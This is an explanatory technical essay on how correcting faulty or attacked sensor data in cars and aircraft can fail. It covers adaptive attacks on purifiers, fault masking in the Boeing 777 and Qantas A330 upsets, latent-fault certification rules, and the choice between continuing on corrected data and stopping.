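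The remaining pixels still responded to the perturbation, and they were often in the same places for different purifiers. Attackers can exploit this shared weakness, which resembles a common-cause fault, so switching at random between purifiers or checking one against another adds less protection than their different designs suggest.

### Staying below the limit

A gate that decides whether to correct an input can make an attack harder, because the attacker must also defeat the gate. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) presents a gated purifier for software that distinguishes real speech from synthetic speech. The system first purifies a recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. If the change is large, which suggests a perturbation, the system purifies the recording strongly.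 Otherwise it passes the original to the detector unchanged, which preserves the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs.

The gate flagged over 90% of the manipulated recordings when attackers didn't know about it, but only about a third when informed attackers kept the change in score just below the limit. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. For one detector, this rate rose from 4.3% with an unaware attacker to 25.0% with an informed one, compared with 64.2% with no defence. A much simpler defence, rounding the sound values, did better against the informed attacker, at 16.7%.

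The gate is probably weaker than those results suggest. To save computing time, Kayhan and Yan used a gradient that ignored the purifier, and they acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. The same shortcut left DiffPure at 86% in the tests by Du and colleagues. Tramèr's theorem is another reason not to expect too much from gates that examine only the suspect input.

Gates on sensor readings have the same weakness. The Kalman filter with a gain of 0.2 has a gate that rejects residuals above 5 m. If each false reading is just under 5 m above the filter's latest prediction, every reading passes and moves the estimate by almost 1 m. At ten readings a second, the estimated gap is 10 m too long after one second and 38 m too long after four.

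A test that adds up residuals over time would catch this attack quickly, because ordinary errors mostly cancel out while the attacker's all have the same sign. The attacker would then have to move the estimate more slowly, which limits the harm in a short encounter with another car but less on a long drone flight. A trustworthy second sensor helps more, because the gap between its readings and the estimate keeps growing however slowly the attacker moves it.

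### Provoking a correction

Correction also creates a way to attack a system whose main sensor is working correctly. Suppose a car brakes according to the distance its camera measures, but uses the radar's distance instead whenever the two differ by more than 5 m. An attacker can leave the camera alone and shift the radar's distance by 10 m, as researchers have done with a cheap copy of a radar chip. The software then replaces the camera's correct distance with the radar's false one.

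In the example of the car approaching another at 8.9 m/s, the brakes should come on when the gap is about 53 m. With the false substitute, they would come on at 43 m, 1.1 seconds late. The car would still have some room, but might not if the gap were closing faster. Without the correction, the same attack on the radar would have no effect on the braking.

ODCA, the distance correction for small cars, has a milder form of this weakness. The A321's computers failed in the same way without an attacker when they rejected the working vane.

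Designers can limit the damage by allowing only corrections that make the car more cautious. If the software always uses the shorter of two conflicting distances, a radar reading that is too long has no effect. Miao and colleagues similarly give the controller the most dangerous situation consistent with a reading. An attacker can still cause needless braking, however, with a reading that is too short. Designers can also have the software replace a reading only when two independent sources contradict it, so that the attacker has to falsify both.

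Image restorers may be vulnerable to a related attack because they are also neural networks. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that fills in hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones. Perturbations too small to see made its reconstructions much worse. The network normally relies on visible patches that resemble the missing one, but the perturbations shifted its attention to distant and dissimilar parts of the image. This suggests that when mud covers part of a camera's view, an attacker could disrupt the reconstruction by altering only the clean part of the picture.

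However, an attacker can disturb a corrector more easily than control its output. Räber and colleagues tried an attack that aimed only to distort the compressor's output as much as possible. Accuracy with the realistic version of CRDR fell from 61.7% to 55.7%, a far smaller loss than when they attacked the compressor and the classifier together. Making a restorer produce a particular false scene, such as an empty lane, would presumably be harder still.

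### What a guarantee covers

Certified methods avoid the cycle of new defences and new attacks by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of it, which makes the method similar to diffusion purification.

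In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the most common answer can't change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a brightness scale that now runs from 0 to 1. The probabilities of the most common and second most common answers are p₁ and p₂. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

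For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The guarantee works because a perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount. The noise spreads the copies widely enough that the shifted set still largely overlaps the original one, so only a limited share of the votes can change. At a distance of 0.64, the leading answer falls from 90% of the votes to 50% in the worst case.

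The software has to estimate these probabilities from a sample. Even if every copy gets the same answer, it takes 66 copies to be 99.9% sure that p₁ is at least 0.9. For a camera with 30 frames a second, the software would have to denoise and classify nearly 2,000 copies every second. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, and a wrong answer on the clean image may be just as stable as a right one.

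A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8 levels gives a perturbation of size 12.2, about 19 times the radius. Stickers exceed the radius by even more for the area they cover. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a perturbation of size √3 = 1.73. This is already outside the guaranteed range, and a sticker covers hundreds of pixels.

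For a similar reason, smoothing cannot give a useful guarantee against false sensor signals. Suppose a system smooths the decision whether to brake by adding noise to the measured distance. To guarantee that decision against a shift of 38 m with the same probabilities, it would need noise with a standard deviation of 38 / 1.28 = 30 m. With that much noise, the measurement would carry no useful information about an 18 m gap. An attacker who shines a laser into a lidar or sends false radio signals to a GPS receiver has no reason to keep the change small, so redundancy and physical checks are better protection against such attacks.

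### Evidence that would justify relying on a purifier

A convincing test would give a separate team full access to the purifier, the gate and the model they protect, and reward it for breaking the combination. The team should use exact gradients wherever possible and average over many random runs. It should also try attacks computed on stand-in purifiers, because if those do better than the direct attack, the direct attack is flawed.

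Two further checks catch most defences that only appear robust. Running the attack for longer should eventually stop reducing accuracy, and accuracy should fall sharply when the attacker can make very large changes. Hyperprior failed the second check because its accuracy under a direct attack was still 77.8% with changes of 16 levels per pixel, while JPEG's was close to zero.

For a car, the team would also need to test with attacks that work on the road, such as stickers seen from changing distances and false radar echoes. The tests should include trials in which the main sensor is correct and the attacker tries to get its reading replaced. The important results are missed road users and collisions in simulation, because a purifier can erase something in the background of an image while preserving the image's label.

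The team should compare the car with the same car without the purifier, and with one whose model had adversarial training using the same amount of computing, testing each against the strongest attack the team can find for it. The purifier is worth having if it clearly reduces failures under attack without adding failures on clean or foggy roads. Sixty test cases are too few to establish that, since measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,500.

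Even a good result would be only an upper limit on the purifier's robustness. Better tests of the same defence lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 42.8% in four years. Designers can still use a purifier to make attacks harder, but in a risk calculation they should assume that an informed attacker will sometimes get past it.

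## How correction can hide real faults

Correction can do harm even when it works well and there is no attacker. If a car with a cracked lens brakes properly on substituted data, its owner has no reason to get the lens repaired. This is called fault masking, where a correction keeps a system working but hides that something is broken. It can leave the system with a latent fault, which is one that no monitor or person has noticed. A latent fault often has no effect by itself, but it uses up redundancy that the system will need when another part fails.

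The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated two airliner upsets that show how this happens.

### A failed accelerometer returns

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur. At about 38,000 feet, the pilots' display indicated that the aircraft was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle then added thrust. The captain pulled the thrust levers back to idle, but the nose rose again and the aircraft climbed 2,000 feet. On the way back to Perth, the captain tried both autopilots, and each time the aircraft banked and pitched down. The captain flew by hand and landed safely.

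ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the upset to a failure four years earlier. The 777 took its acceleration data from a unit with six accelerometers, more than it needed, so that it could keep working when one failed. The sequence was as follows:

1. On 13 June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most accelerometers read zero when they fail, but this one gave a high value. The unit stopped using it and stored a maintenance message.
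2. After a restart of the aircraft's electrical system, the unit's software no longer treated accelerometer 5 as faulty. The record of the failure still existed, but the start-up program did not check it.
3. On 1 August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it but brought accelerometer 5 back into the calculation, and the false values reached the flight controls. The upset began about a second later.

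The programming error behind the second step had been in every version of the software, but in version 3 other functions happened to suppress its effect. Version 4, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. The certification tests did not reveal it because none combined an accelerometer stuck at a high value, a restart and a second failure.

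Another safeguard limited the first pitch-up. The flight computer compared some of the unit's values with those from a separate backup unit and used the middle value. Boeing's engineers had added this check to guard against false outputs from the main unit, and they kept it even after they concluded from later analysis that such outputs could not occur.

Maintenance staff could have read the stored message on the ground at any time, but Boeing did not require airlines to replace the unit because of that message alone. Boeing told the ATSB that airlines decided whether to replace it "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". The unit already had this message when only one part had failed. One of its four processors then failed in November 2004 and one of its six gyroscopes in May 2005, bringing the total to three failed parts before the flight, but neither failure produced a new message.

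### What masking saves and what it costs

Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, used the 777 case to examine how masking affects the people around a system. They credit the backup unit with helping to prevent something worse, and they do not oppose fault tolerance. Masking also gives pilots fewer checklists to work through and lets mechanics leave minor failures until a planned service instead of repairing them under time pressure.

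The harm comes with the second failure. If mechanics miss the first fault, even at a major service, the aircraft flies on without the protection everyone assumes it has. The pilots do not know this, and they are not trained to handle the effects of a second failure because the designers expected the redundancy to prevent them. Boeing's other aircraft had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777 did not, since its software was supposed to switch to a good source automatically. When the false readings came, the crew could not tell which instruments to trust, although the pitch and roll displays and the standby instruments were correct.

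Johnson and Holloway conclude that crews need some way to see what the software is hiding whenever designers cannot guarantee that the redundancy will work. Their argument is convincing for the pilots but less so for the mechanics, because the software did report the first failure to the mechanics. A monitor had found the accelerometer fault in 2001, so it was not strictly latent then. It became dangerous because the software lost track of it and nobody had a duty to repair it. A log of corrections would therefore not have been enough without a deadline for acting on it.

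### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

The second upset came on 7 October 2008, when Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units began sending data with false spikes, and two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 people had serious injuries. After a second, milder pitch-down, the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

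The computers were reacting to a false angle of attack. They received three values of this angle and normally used the average of the first two. The ATSB describes how they corrected a bad value:

- If value 1 or 2 moved too far from the middle one of the three, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
- If the bad value lasted longer than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.
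- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next reading without comparing it with the others and without the usual limit on how fast the result could change.

The method handled a single spike, a lasting jump or a gradual runaway well. It failed when one short spike started the holding period and a second was present when it ended. Airbus matched the first pitch-down in simulations by assuming that the true angle was 2.3 degrees and the second spike read 50.6. The average of the two is about 26 degrees, so the computers acted as if the aircraft were about to stall. Two protective functions moved the elevators by a total of 10 degrees, and for about 1.8 seconds the captain's stick had no effect on the pitch.

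Airbus added the 1.2-second holding period when it redesigned the method to fix an earlier problem. In December 1991, during a test flight of the closely related A340, two sensors on one side of the aircraft were briefly wrong, and the original software rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus considered spikes when it reviewed, simulated and tested the new version, but not this pattern of them.

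The same unit had already caused a similar flood of changing messages on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006, with no effect on the flight controls. Mechanics tested the unit as its manufacturer prescribed, found nothing wrong, and returned the aircraft to service. After the 2008 flight, extensive tests again found no fault. Once the abnormal behaviour started, it continued until someone switched the unit off, and the unit worked normally after a restart.

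The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with only one known pitch-down of this kind. The ATSB considered this rate acceptable under the certification rules, which allowed a failure of this severity about once in ten million flight hours. But one event in 28 million hours is also consistent with a true rate of one in six million, so the flight record could not prove that the aircraft met the limit.

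ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes how Airbus redesigned the algorithm, removing the 1.2-second holding period and adding a check for oscillating values. If one sensor's data oscillates, the computers now reject its unit for the rest of the flight. Until the new software was ready, pilots had to switch off a malfunctioning unit by hand. In December 2008, the crew of another Qantas A330 did so 28 seconds after similar spikes began, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

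### From fixed rules to learned correction

Neither aircraft used AI for these corrections. Engineers had written every rule, and after each upset they could find the faulty one and change it. The two failures are still relevant to learned correction because both came from general features of replacing bad readings. A corrector has to keep track of which sensors it has marked as unreliable, and it relies on assumptions about how long faults last and how often they return.

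In a trained network, these assumptions are not written down anywhere. A network trained on isolated spikes may handle repeated ones badly, and nobody can find the equivalent of the 1.2 seconds by reading the program. Testers have to search for it by varying the timing, size and order of faults, and by including restarts between them.

Learned correction can also be harder to notice in operation. The A330's holding period had a definite start and end, so software could have counted each occurrence. A network that adjusts every reading slightly produces no separate events to count. If a camera drifts, the average correction might grow from 0.1 m in January to 0.8 m in June while the corrected distances look equally good in both months, and a better corrector can hide the drift for longer.

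Accident rates for airliners do not apply to cars, because a modern airliner has two trained pilots, regular inspections and a legal system for investigating failures, and most cars have none of these.

### The chance of a second failure

How much concealment matters depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that one sensor has failed and that the part covering for it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that the second part fails within t hours is

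1 − e^(−λt).

For a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, this gives:

| Hours until someone repairs the first fault | Chance of a double failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 26% |

An airliner that flies 12 hours a day takes almost seven years to reach 30,000 hours. A private car may be driven only 400 hours a year, so a fault hidden for 15 years is present for 6,000 driving hours, and the chance of a second failure in that time is about 6%. That is still 600 times the chance of a second failure when the first fault is repaired within 10 hours.

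The formula assumes that the failures are independent, so a common cause would make the true risk higher. But a second failure does not always cause harm. Investigators of the 777 upset learned of four other units of the same type in which two accelerometers had failed, and there were no reports of false output from any of them.

Masking can therefore cancel the benefit of correction. Suppose correction prevents 99 out of 100 accidents that a single failure would cause, but also extends the time to repair from 10 hours to 30,000. Double failures then become about 2,600 times more likely. Whether the system is safer overall depends on how bad a double failure is.

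### How the rules treat latent faults

Rule 25.1309 sets the safety requirements for systems on large aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened it in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Until then, US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft with an undetected failure that could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. European rules had closed this gap in 2020.

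The new rule applies to designs that manufacturers submit for certification. They must eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical and otherwise keep them as short as possible. If two failures together could cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay latent for more than a single flight, the manufacturer must also show three things:

- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once the latent failure is present, the chance of the catastrophe is still remote.
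- The combined probability of the latent failures that could pair with any one further failure is no more than 1 in 1,000.

Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance for the rule, a catastrophic combination of failures may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If the second failure has a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, the probability that the first is already present can be at most 1 in 10,000. If the first failure has the same rate, checks for it can be at most 10 hours apart, because 10 / 100,000 = 1 / 10,000.

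For dangerous latent failures in general, the guidance allows the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time to be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would permit 100 hours of exposure in this case. The FAA had proposed putting this limit in the rule itself but moved it to the guidance after manufacturers and other regulators objected. The guidance ranks automatic monitoring above start-up checks, and start-up checks above scheduled maintenance at long intervals.

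These calculations cover part failures but not design mistakes, which the FAA expects manufacturers to control through careful development and testing. The start-up error in the 777 and the holding period in the A330 were design mistakes, so no limit on exposure time would have revealed them. A time limit could still have prevented the 2005 upset, because the programming error was harmless unless a failed accelerometer was left in the unit. It is uncertain whether the present rule would have imposed such a limit, since the unit had detected the failure and stored a message.

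For cars, ISO 26262 defines a latent fault as one that needs a second fault to do harm and that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices in time. It measures them as follows:

latent-fault metric = 1 − rate of latent faults / rate of all faults that are not dangerous alone.

For functions in the strictest safety class, the target for the latent-fault metric is at least 90%. Correction can lower the metric by hiding faults from the driver. Suppose a camera system has 200 faults covered by the metric per billion hours. Monitors detect 100, drivers notice 90 because the car behaves oddly, and 10 remain latent, so the metric is 95%. If a new corrector makes the car behave normally in those 90 cases without reporting them, 100 faults are latent and the metric falls to 50%. The carmaker can restore it by having the corrector report each fault, which doesn't make the correction any less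 effective.

The metric counts only random hardware faults. Mud on the lens, a badly trained network and a programming error are all outside it.

### One sensor's fault spread over two

Correction can also hide a fault by spreading the error across sensors. Many systems adjust their sensors to agree with a combined estimate. Suppose the true distance to the car ahead is 18 m, the radar reads 18 m, and the camera has drifted to 20 m. The software averages the two readings to get 19 m. It then learns an offset of −1 m for the camera and +1 m for the radar, so both then read 19 m.

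The residuals are now zero, so no alarm will sound, but the distance is 1 m too long and the radar, which was accurate before, is now wrong too. If the camera later fails completely, the system falls back on a radar reading that still contains half of the camera's error. Engineers who reconcile flow measurements in chemical plants call this spread of error smearing. To avoid it, designers can calibrate each sensor against something independent, such as an object at a known distance, and limit how far any learned offset may move.

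The A330 upset shows how confusing a fault becomes when several systems use the faulty data. The warning system reported heating failures on the captain's external sensors, although tests found no fault in the heating computer. The flight computers also reported faults in themselves. Each has two channels that check each other, and the channels read the spikes at slightly different moments. Their results therefore disagreed, and healthy computers stopped performing some of their functions.

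One of the crew's corrective steps spread the bad data further. They switched the captain's attitude display to unit 3, as the checklist required. Unit 3 then began using air data from the faulty unit 1 because the captain's air data switch was still in its normal position. The only warning that named the air data part of unit 1 came from unit 3, half an hour after the spikes began.

### True readings that look like errors

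A system sometimes removes a correct reading. The A340's software did this on its test flight in 1991, and the A321's computers did it in 2014 when they rejected the only vane that was not frozen. The correction then hides a real event, and the log may list a healthy sensor as faulty.

A car faces the same problem when another vehicle cuts in. Suppose the nearest vehicle is 60 m ahead and another moves into the lane 18 m ahead. The measured distance falls by 42 m within a tenth of a second, which is faster than the distance to a single vehicle could change. A check based on the laws of motion would treat the reading as a spike. If the software then held the old value for 1.2 seconds while the gap closed at 8.9 m/s, the car would be about 7 m from the new vehicle before the software accepted the correct distance.

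Learned correctors are especially likely to mistake a real cut-in for a spike if spikes are common in their training data and cut-ins are rare. Allowing only corrections that make the car more cautious limits the damage from attackers and also helps prevent this mistake, because the software then accepts a sudden drop in measured distance immediately.

People can also discard a true warning if they have learned to expect false ones. The ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning involving an Airbus A320* concerns a flight from Perth in September 2015. Water in the airspeed sensors caused false speeds at times during take-off and climb. The speed readings had recovered by the time the crew compared them, so the crew followed the procedure and concluded that the angle-of-attack readings were the problem. According to the procedure, this carried a risk of false stall warnings.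 When a stall warning sounded during the approach, the crew disregarded it, but it was real. It stopped after six seconds and the aircraft landed safely.

### Keeping the fault visible

The most useful remedy is to monitor the raw data. A system can send the brakes a corrected reading and still send the original to a separate monitor. For example, if the software running the distance-correction algorithm for small cars stored the disagreement between camera and lidar, a monitor could use it to detect faults.

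Counting corrections would reveal many faults. At ten readings a second, a car processes 36,000 distances an hour. If the software normally corrects 0.1% of them, it makes about 36 corrections an hour. A cracked lens that raises the share to 2% would raise the number to about 720, which would be obvious within minutes. Detecting slow drift requires an average rather than a count. For restored images, the software can record which pixels it filled in. If the same pixels need filling on every trip, in all weather, the cause is probably the lens or the camera.

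The monitor should not depend on the sensor's own self-test. On the A330, the faulty unit's memory contained no fault records from the flight, but the other two units had recorded problems with the data they received from it. However, this kind of monitoring needs a second source of data.

Fault records also have to survive a restart. A sensor that has failed should stay excluded until it passes a test, and the start-up program should check the record every time. After the 777 upset, the manufacturer tested its new software by making several parts fail and then switching the power off and on. However, a strict lockout would disable sensors after harmless, temporary problems such as a patch of fog. To avoid such unnecessary lockouts, the 777's software let parts return after temporary faults. A reasonable compromise is to use a sensor with a temporary fault only as a check on the others at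 first, and to use it for control again after a period without errors.

Each part should have its own record, in addition to the vehicle's. The airline that operated the A330 kept a history for each air data unit, but it included reported problems only if they led to the unit's removal. The ATSB found that this was normal in the industry. A unit could therefore malfunction and then pass a ground test without the problem appearing in its history.

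Limits on correction help when monitoring fails. A limit on the size of each correction keeps a bad one from doing much damage at once, as the middle-value check did on the 777. A limit on the number of corrections is based on the same principle as Airbus's new check for oscillating values, that frequent corrections are evidence of a broken sensor. The double-failure calculation could set a limit on how long the system runs on corrected data. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours and the designers accept a 0.1% chance of a double failure, the system may run for 100 hours before someone has to repair it.

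All these limits withdraw the correction when the sensor is at its worst, so they are safe only if the system has an adequate fallback.

### Too many alerts

Critics of more reporting reply that people ignore alerts when there are too many, and the evidence supports them. The Qantas crew received many warnings, most of them false, and none indicated a problem with the flight controls before the nose dropped. On the A320, the important alert was the one about disagreeing air data, but higher-priority engine alerts pushed it off the seven-line display. The crew did not get to it until the speeds had returned to normal. Airbus responded by raising the alert's priority rather than adding another alert.

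But this is an argument against showing every correction to the driver, not against recording it. Nobody could use 36 alerts an hour, while a computer can store 36 entries easily. The system can then decide who needs to know:

- It logs every correction and shows none of them by default.
- It sends the workshop one message per fault when corrections become frequent, and updates the message when another part fails.
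- It tells the driver when a sensor no longer has a backup, with a date by which to repair it.
- It gives an urgent warning only when the driver has to act at once.

The A320 already makes a similar distinction. A failure that only reduces redundancy produces an amber message without a sound, while a dangerous failure sets off a red light and a repeated chime.

People can postpone acting on silent messages indefinitely, as the 777 case showed. A deadline that the car enforces would be more reliable. For example, the car could refuse to start automated driving after 100 hours without a repair, but still let the owner drive by hand. The trigger must require repeated evidence of a fault, because owners would soon demand the removal of the deadline if false alarms often set it off. The FAA likewise asks manufacturers to assess nuisance alerts as well as missing ones.

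### Measuring how often masking occurs

Nobody can use the two upsets to calculate how often masking happens. Airbus and the maker of the air data units knew of three cases of the spikes in 128 million hours of operation, and a search of reports from a large share of Airbus flights found no others. But both companies told the ATSB that they would probably not hear of such an event if the unit then passed its ground test. The known cases also include only those that crews noticed, and people tend to miss masked faults.

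Manufacturers could measure masking by choosing cars at random, including those without any alerts, testing every sensor on a bench, and comparing the results with the cars' logs. A fault counts as masked if the bench test finds it, the software had been correcting it, and nobody had reported it. If one car in 1,000 has such a fault, inspecting 10,000 cars would reveal about ten and put the true rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000.

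For each fault, the log should contain the raw and corrected readings, the part's serial number, the software version, every restart, and the dates of the first correction, the first alert and the repair. The time from first correction to repair is the t in the double-failure formula. Manufacturers would also need the hours driven, the number of second failures, and the results for parts that passed a workshop test and later malfunctioned again.

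Comparing groups of cars would show which remedies work. All the cars would use the same correction software, but only half would send messages to a workshop, each with a repair deadline. If the median time to repair fell from 2,000 hours to 100, the chance of a second failure in the example would fall from about 2% to 0.1%.

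## When continuing on corrected data is safer than stopping

A system that stops correcting a faulty sensor has to do something else instead, and the alternative may be more dangerous than an occasional wrong correction. To choose between them, designers can compare the expected harm. Continuing on corrected data is better than the fallback when

p × H + M < F.

Here p is the chance that the correction is dangerously wrong, H is the harm if it is, M is the expected harm from any fault that the correction hides, and F is the expected harm of the fallback. Chow's rule for rejecting inputs compares the same kinds of loss but treats them as fixed. For a moving machine, H and F depend heavily on its location.

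### One correction in two places

Suppose a car's software can replace a lost distance reading for ten seconds, and the replacement is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 uses. Briefly holding up other drivers counts as 1 point of harm, and a high-speed crash counts as 1,000,000. All the figures are invented.

In a car park, a wrong correction causes a slow collision. The average penalty is 20,000 points, because a few such collisions injure someone. The penalty for stopping, F, is 1 point. In a live motorway lane, a wrong correction causes a high-speed crash. Stopping there is also dangerous. One stop in 1,000 ends with another vehicle hitting the car at speed, so F is 1,000 points.

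To estimate M, suppose one correction in 100 hides a broken part for 100 hours. The chance of a second failure in that time is about 0.1%, by the double-failure calculation. If a second failure causes a high-speed crash, M is 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10 points. M is the same in both places because a fault hidden in a car park can cause a crash on a motorway a week later.

| | Car park | Live motorway lane |
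|---|---|---|
| Harm from wrong corrections (p × H) | 2 | 100 |
| Harm from hidden faults (M) | 10 | 10 |
| Continuing, total | 12 | 110 |
| Stopping (F) | 1 | 1,000 |

The car should stop in the car park but continue on corrected data on the motorway, because stopping does 1,000 times as much harm on the motorway as in the car park, while a wrong correction does 50 times as much.

The motorway result holds only for a short time, because every ten seconds on corrected data adds 100 points. After about 100 seconds, the total for continuing equals the total for stopping in the lane. If the car can reach the hard shoulder in 20 seconds and a stop there adds 50 points, the total is 2 × 100 + 50 = 250. Unless the sensor is likely to recover within about 24 seconds, the best plan is to use the corrected data only until the car reaches the shoulder.

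### When the error rate is uncertain

Designers rarely know p well. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the correction is wrong once in 10,000 uses and a 10% chance that it is wrong once in 100. The average value of p is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. The expected loss from continuing on the motorway for ten seconds becomes 1,090 + 10 = 1,100 points, which makes stopping in the lane slightly better, even though one in 10,000 is still by far the most likely rate.

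A modest amount of testing can reverse the choice again. If the true rate of dangerous errors were one in 100 uses, the correction would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without one. So after 300 uses without a dangerous error, the designers should lower their estimate of the chance that they misjudged the rate from 10% to about 0.6%. The expected harm from continuing then falls to about 165 points. But the designers have to test the correction in the conditions where the car will rely on it, since 300 successes in sunshine are little evidence that it works in fog.

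The harm of stopping is also uncertain. On a quiet road at midday, perhaps only one stop in 20,000 leads to a crash, which puts F at 50 points and favours stopping. A designer who assumes the worst plausible error rate for the correction should also assume the worst plausible crash rate for the stop, because using the worst case only for the correction biases the comparison towards stopping.

### How aviation limits both risks

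Satellite navigation engineers already calculate both sides of this comparison and set a limit for each:

- Integrity risk is the probability that the position is wrong by more than a permitted distance, called the alert limit, and the receiver raises no alarm.
- Continuity risk is the probability that guidance stops unexpectedly after the aircraft has begun an operation that relies on it.

*Bounding Continuity Risk in H-ARAIM FDE*, by Zhai, Joerger and Pervan, calculates the risk of being misled by guidance (integrity risk) and the risk of losing it (continuity risk) for a planned system in which an aircraft's receiver checks navigation satellites against one another. The paper uses an integrity risk limit of one in 10 million per hour. The International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) limits for continuity risk range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million per hour, and get stricter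 as more aircraft use the same service at once. In the busiest airspace, the limit for losing guidance can therefore be stricter than the limit for being misled by it.

A receiver that detects faults but can't correct them would lose guidance too often. Each GPS satellite has a fault about once in 100,000 hours. With ten in view, the receiver would lose guidance about once in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit of one in a million that Zhai and colleagues used as their example. The receiver therefore also needs to exclude the faulty satellite and carry on with the rest:

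1. It computes the position from all satellites, then again without each suspect satellite or group of satellites.
2. If the results differ too much, it picks the suspect whose removal changes the position most, relative to normal noise.
3. It tests the remaining satellites against one another. If they agree, guidance continues. If they don't, the receiver tries the next suspect, and it raises an alarm if no choice passes.

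Exclusion lowers continuity risk but raises integrity risk. The receiver may exclude the wrong satellite, and even a correct exclusion leaves fewer satellites, which usually makes the position less precise. Suppose a fault occurs once per 10,000 hours, and in one fault out of 10,000 the receiver excludes the wrong satellite and the position becomes dangerously wrong. This adds one dangerous error per 100 million hours, a tenth of the permitted integrity risk. In return, the receiver avoids nearly all the interruptions.

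*Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM*, by Joerger, Racelis and colleagues, shows how much redundancy this takes by simulating a day of reception around the world with an alert limit of 556 m. With GPS and its European counterpart Galileo together, a receiver met the requirements all day in 99.9% of the world under older assumptions, but in only 62% under more realistic ones. The newer assumptions divide the permitted integrity risk among all the exclusions the receiver might make and account for the many separate chances of an error within an hour. With GPS alone, on a single frequency, the figure was 0.04%.

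The choice also depends on the phase of flight. According to Joerger and colleagues, flight between airports requires exclusion, while detection alone can be enough for guidance during the approach to landing. An approach is short, and the pilots can usually break it off and climb away. Operations such as departures are much harder to abort, and losing guidance during one gives pilots and air traffic controllers extra work at a bad moment.

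### Recovery deadlines

An accurate correction may not stay accurate long enough to be useful. The recovery deadline is the time left before a machine reaches an unsafe state if nothing corrects it.

Suppose a car loses its lane camera on a straight road at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) while pointing one degree off the direction of the lane. It drifts sideways at 0.39 m/s. With 0.9 m to spare on each side, it begins to leave the lane after 2.3 seconds. Braking immediately at 4 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds, during which the car drifts 1.1 m, so it would still leave the lane and needs corrected lane data even to stop safely.

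The car could estimate its position in the lane from the last good image, its speed and a gyroscope. If the gyroscope is wrong by 0.05 degrees per second, the position error grows with the square of the time and reaches 0.9 m after 9.6 seconds. Since braking to a stop takes 5.6 seconds, the car can wait 4 seconds for the camera to recover before braking. If the gyroscope error is four times larger, the estimate is usable for only 4.8 seconds, so the car must brake immediately at 4.7 m/s² to stop within that time.

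The longest safe wait is therefore how long the correction stays accurate minus how long the fallback takes. If the correction doesn't cover the danger, the machine must also act before its recovery deadline.

If the car approaching a slower one at 8.9 m/s brakes at 6 m/s², it gets 6.7 m closer before their speeds match. To avoid a collision from 18 m away, it has to start braking within 1.3 seconds, less than the 2.5 seconds a driver might need to react. From 60 m away, it has 6 seconds. Keeping a longer distance may therefore be an easier way to gain time than improving the correction.

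### Acting on the most dangerous possibility

Control engineers describe the same limit with a control invariant set, a set of safe states in which the machine always has some action that keeps it inside the set. A car that leaves the set may have no way to avoid a crash. Miao and colleagues designed their correction for cruise control to keep a car inside such a set even when the car's exact state is unknown.

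Their method starts from a perception contract, which lists the readings that a network might give for each true situation in a given range of weather. For the contract to be valid, the network's actual reading must always be on the list (Miao and colleagues call this conformance), and the controller must keep the car in the safe set whichever listed reading it receives.

On the road, the software knows the reading and needs the true situation, so it uses the contract in reverse. The preimage of a reading is the set of all situations that could have produced it:

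preimage of y = all situations x for which y is on the list for x.

Suppose the contract allows the network, in fog, to read anything from 16 to 60 m when the true distance is 18 m, and from 40 to 65 m when it is 45 m. A reading of 56 m is possible in both cases, so the preimage contains both distances. The software gives the controller the most dangerous distance in the preimage, 18 m, and the car brakes.

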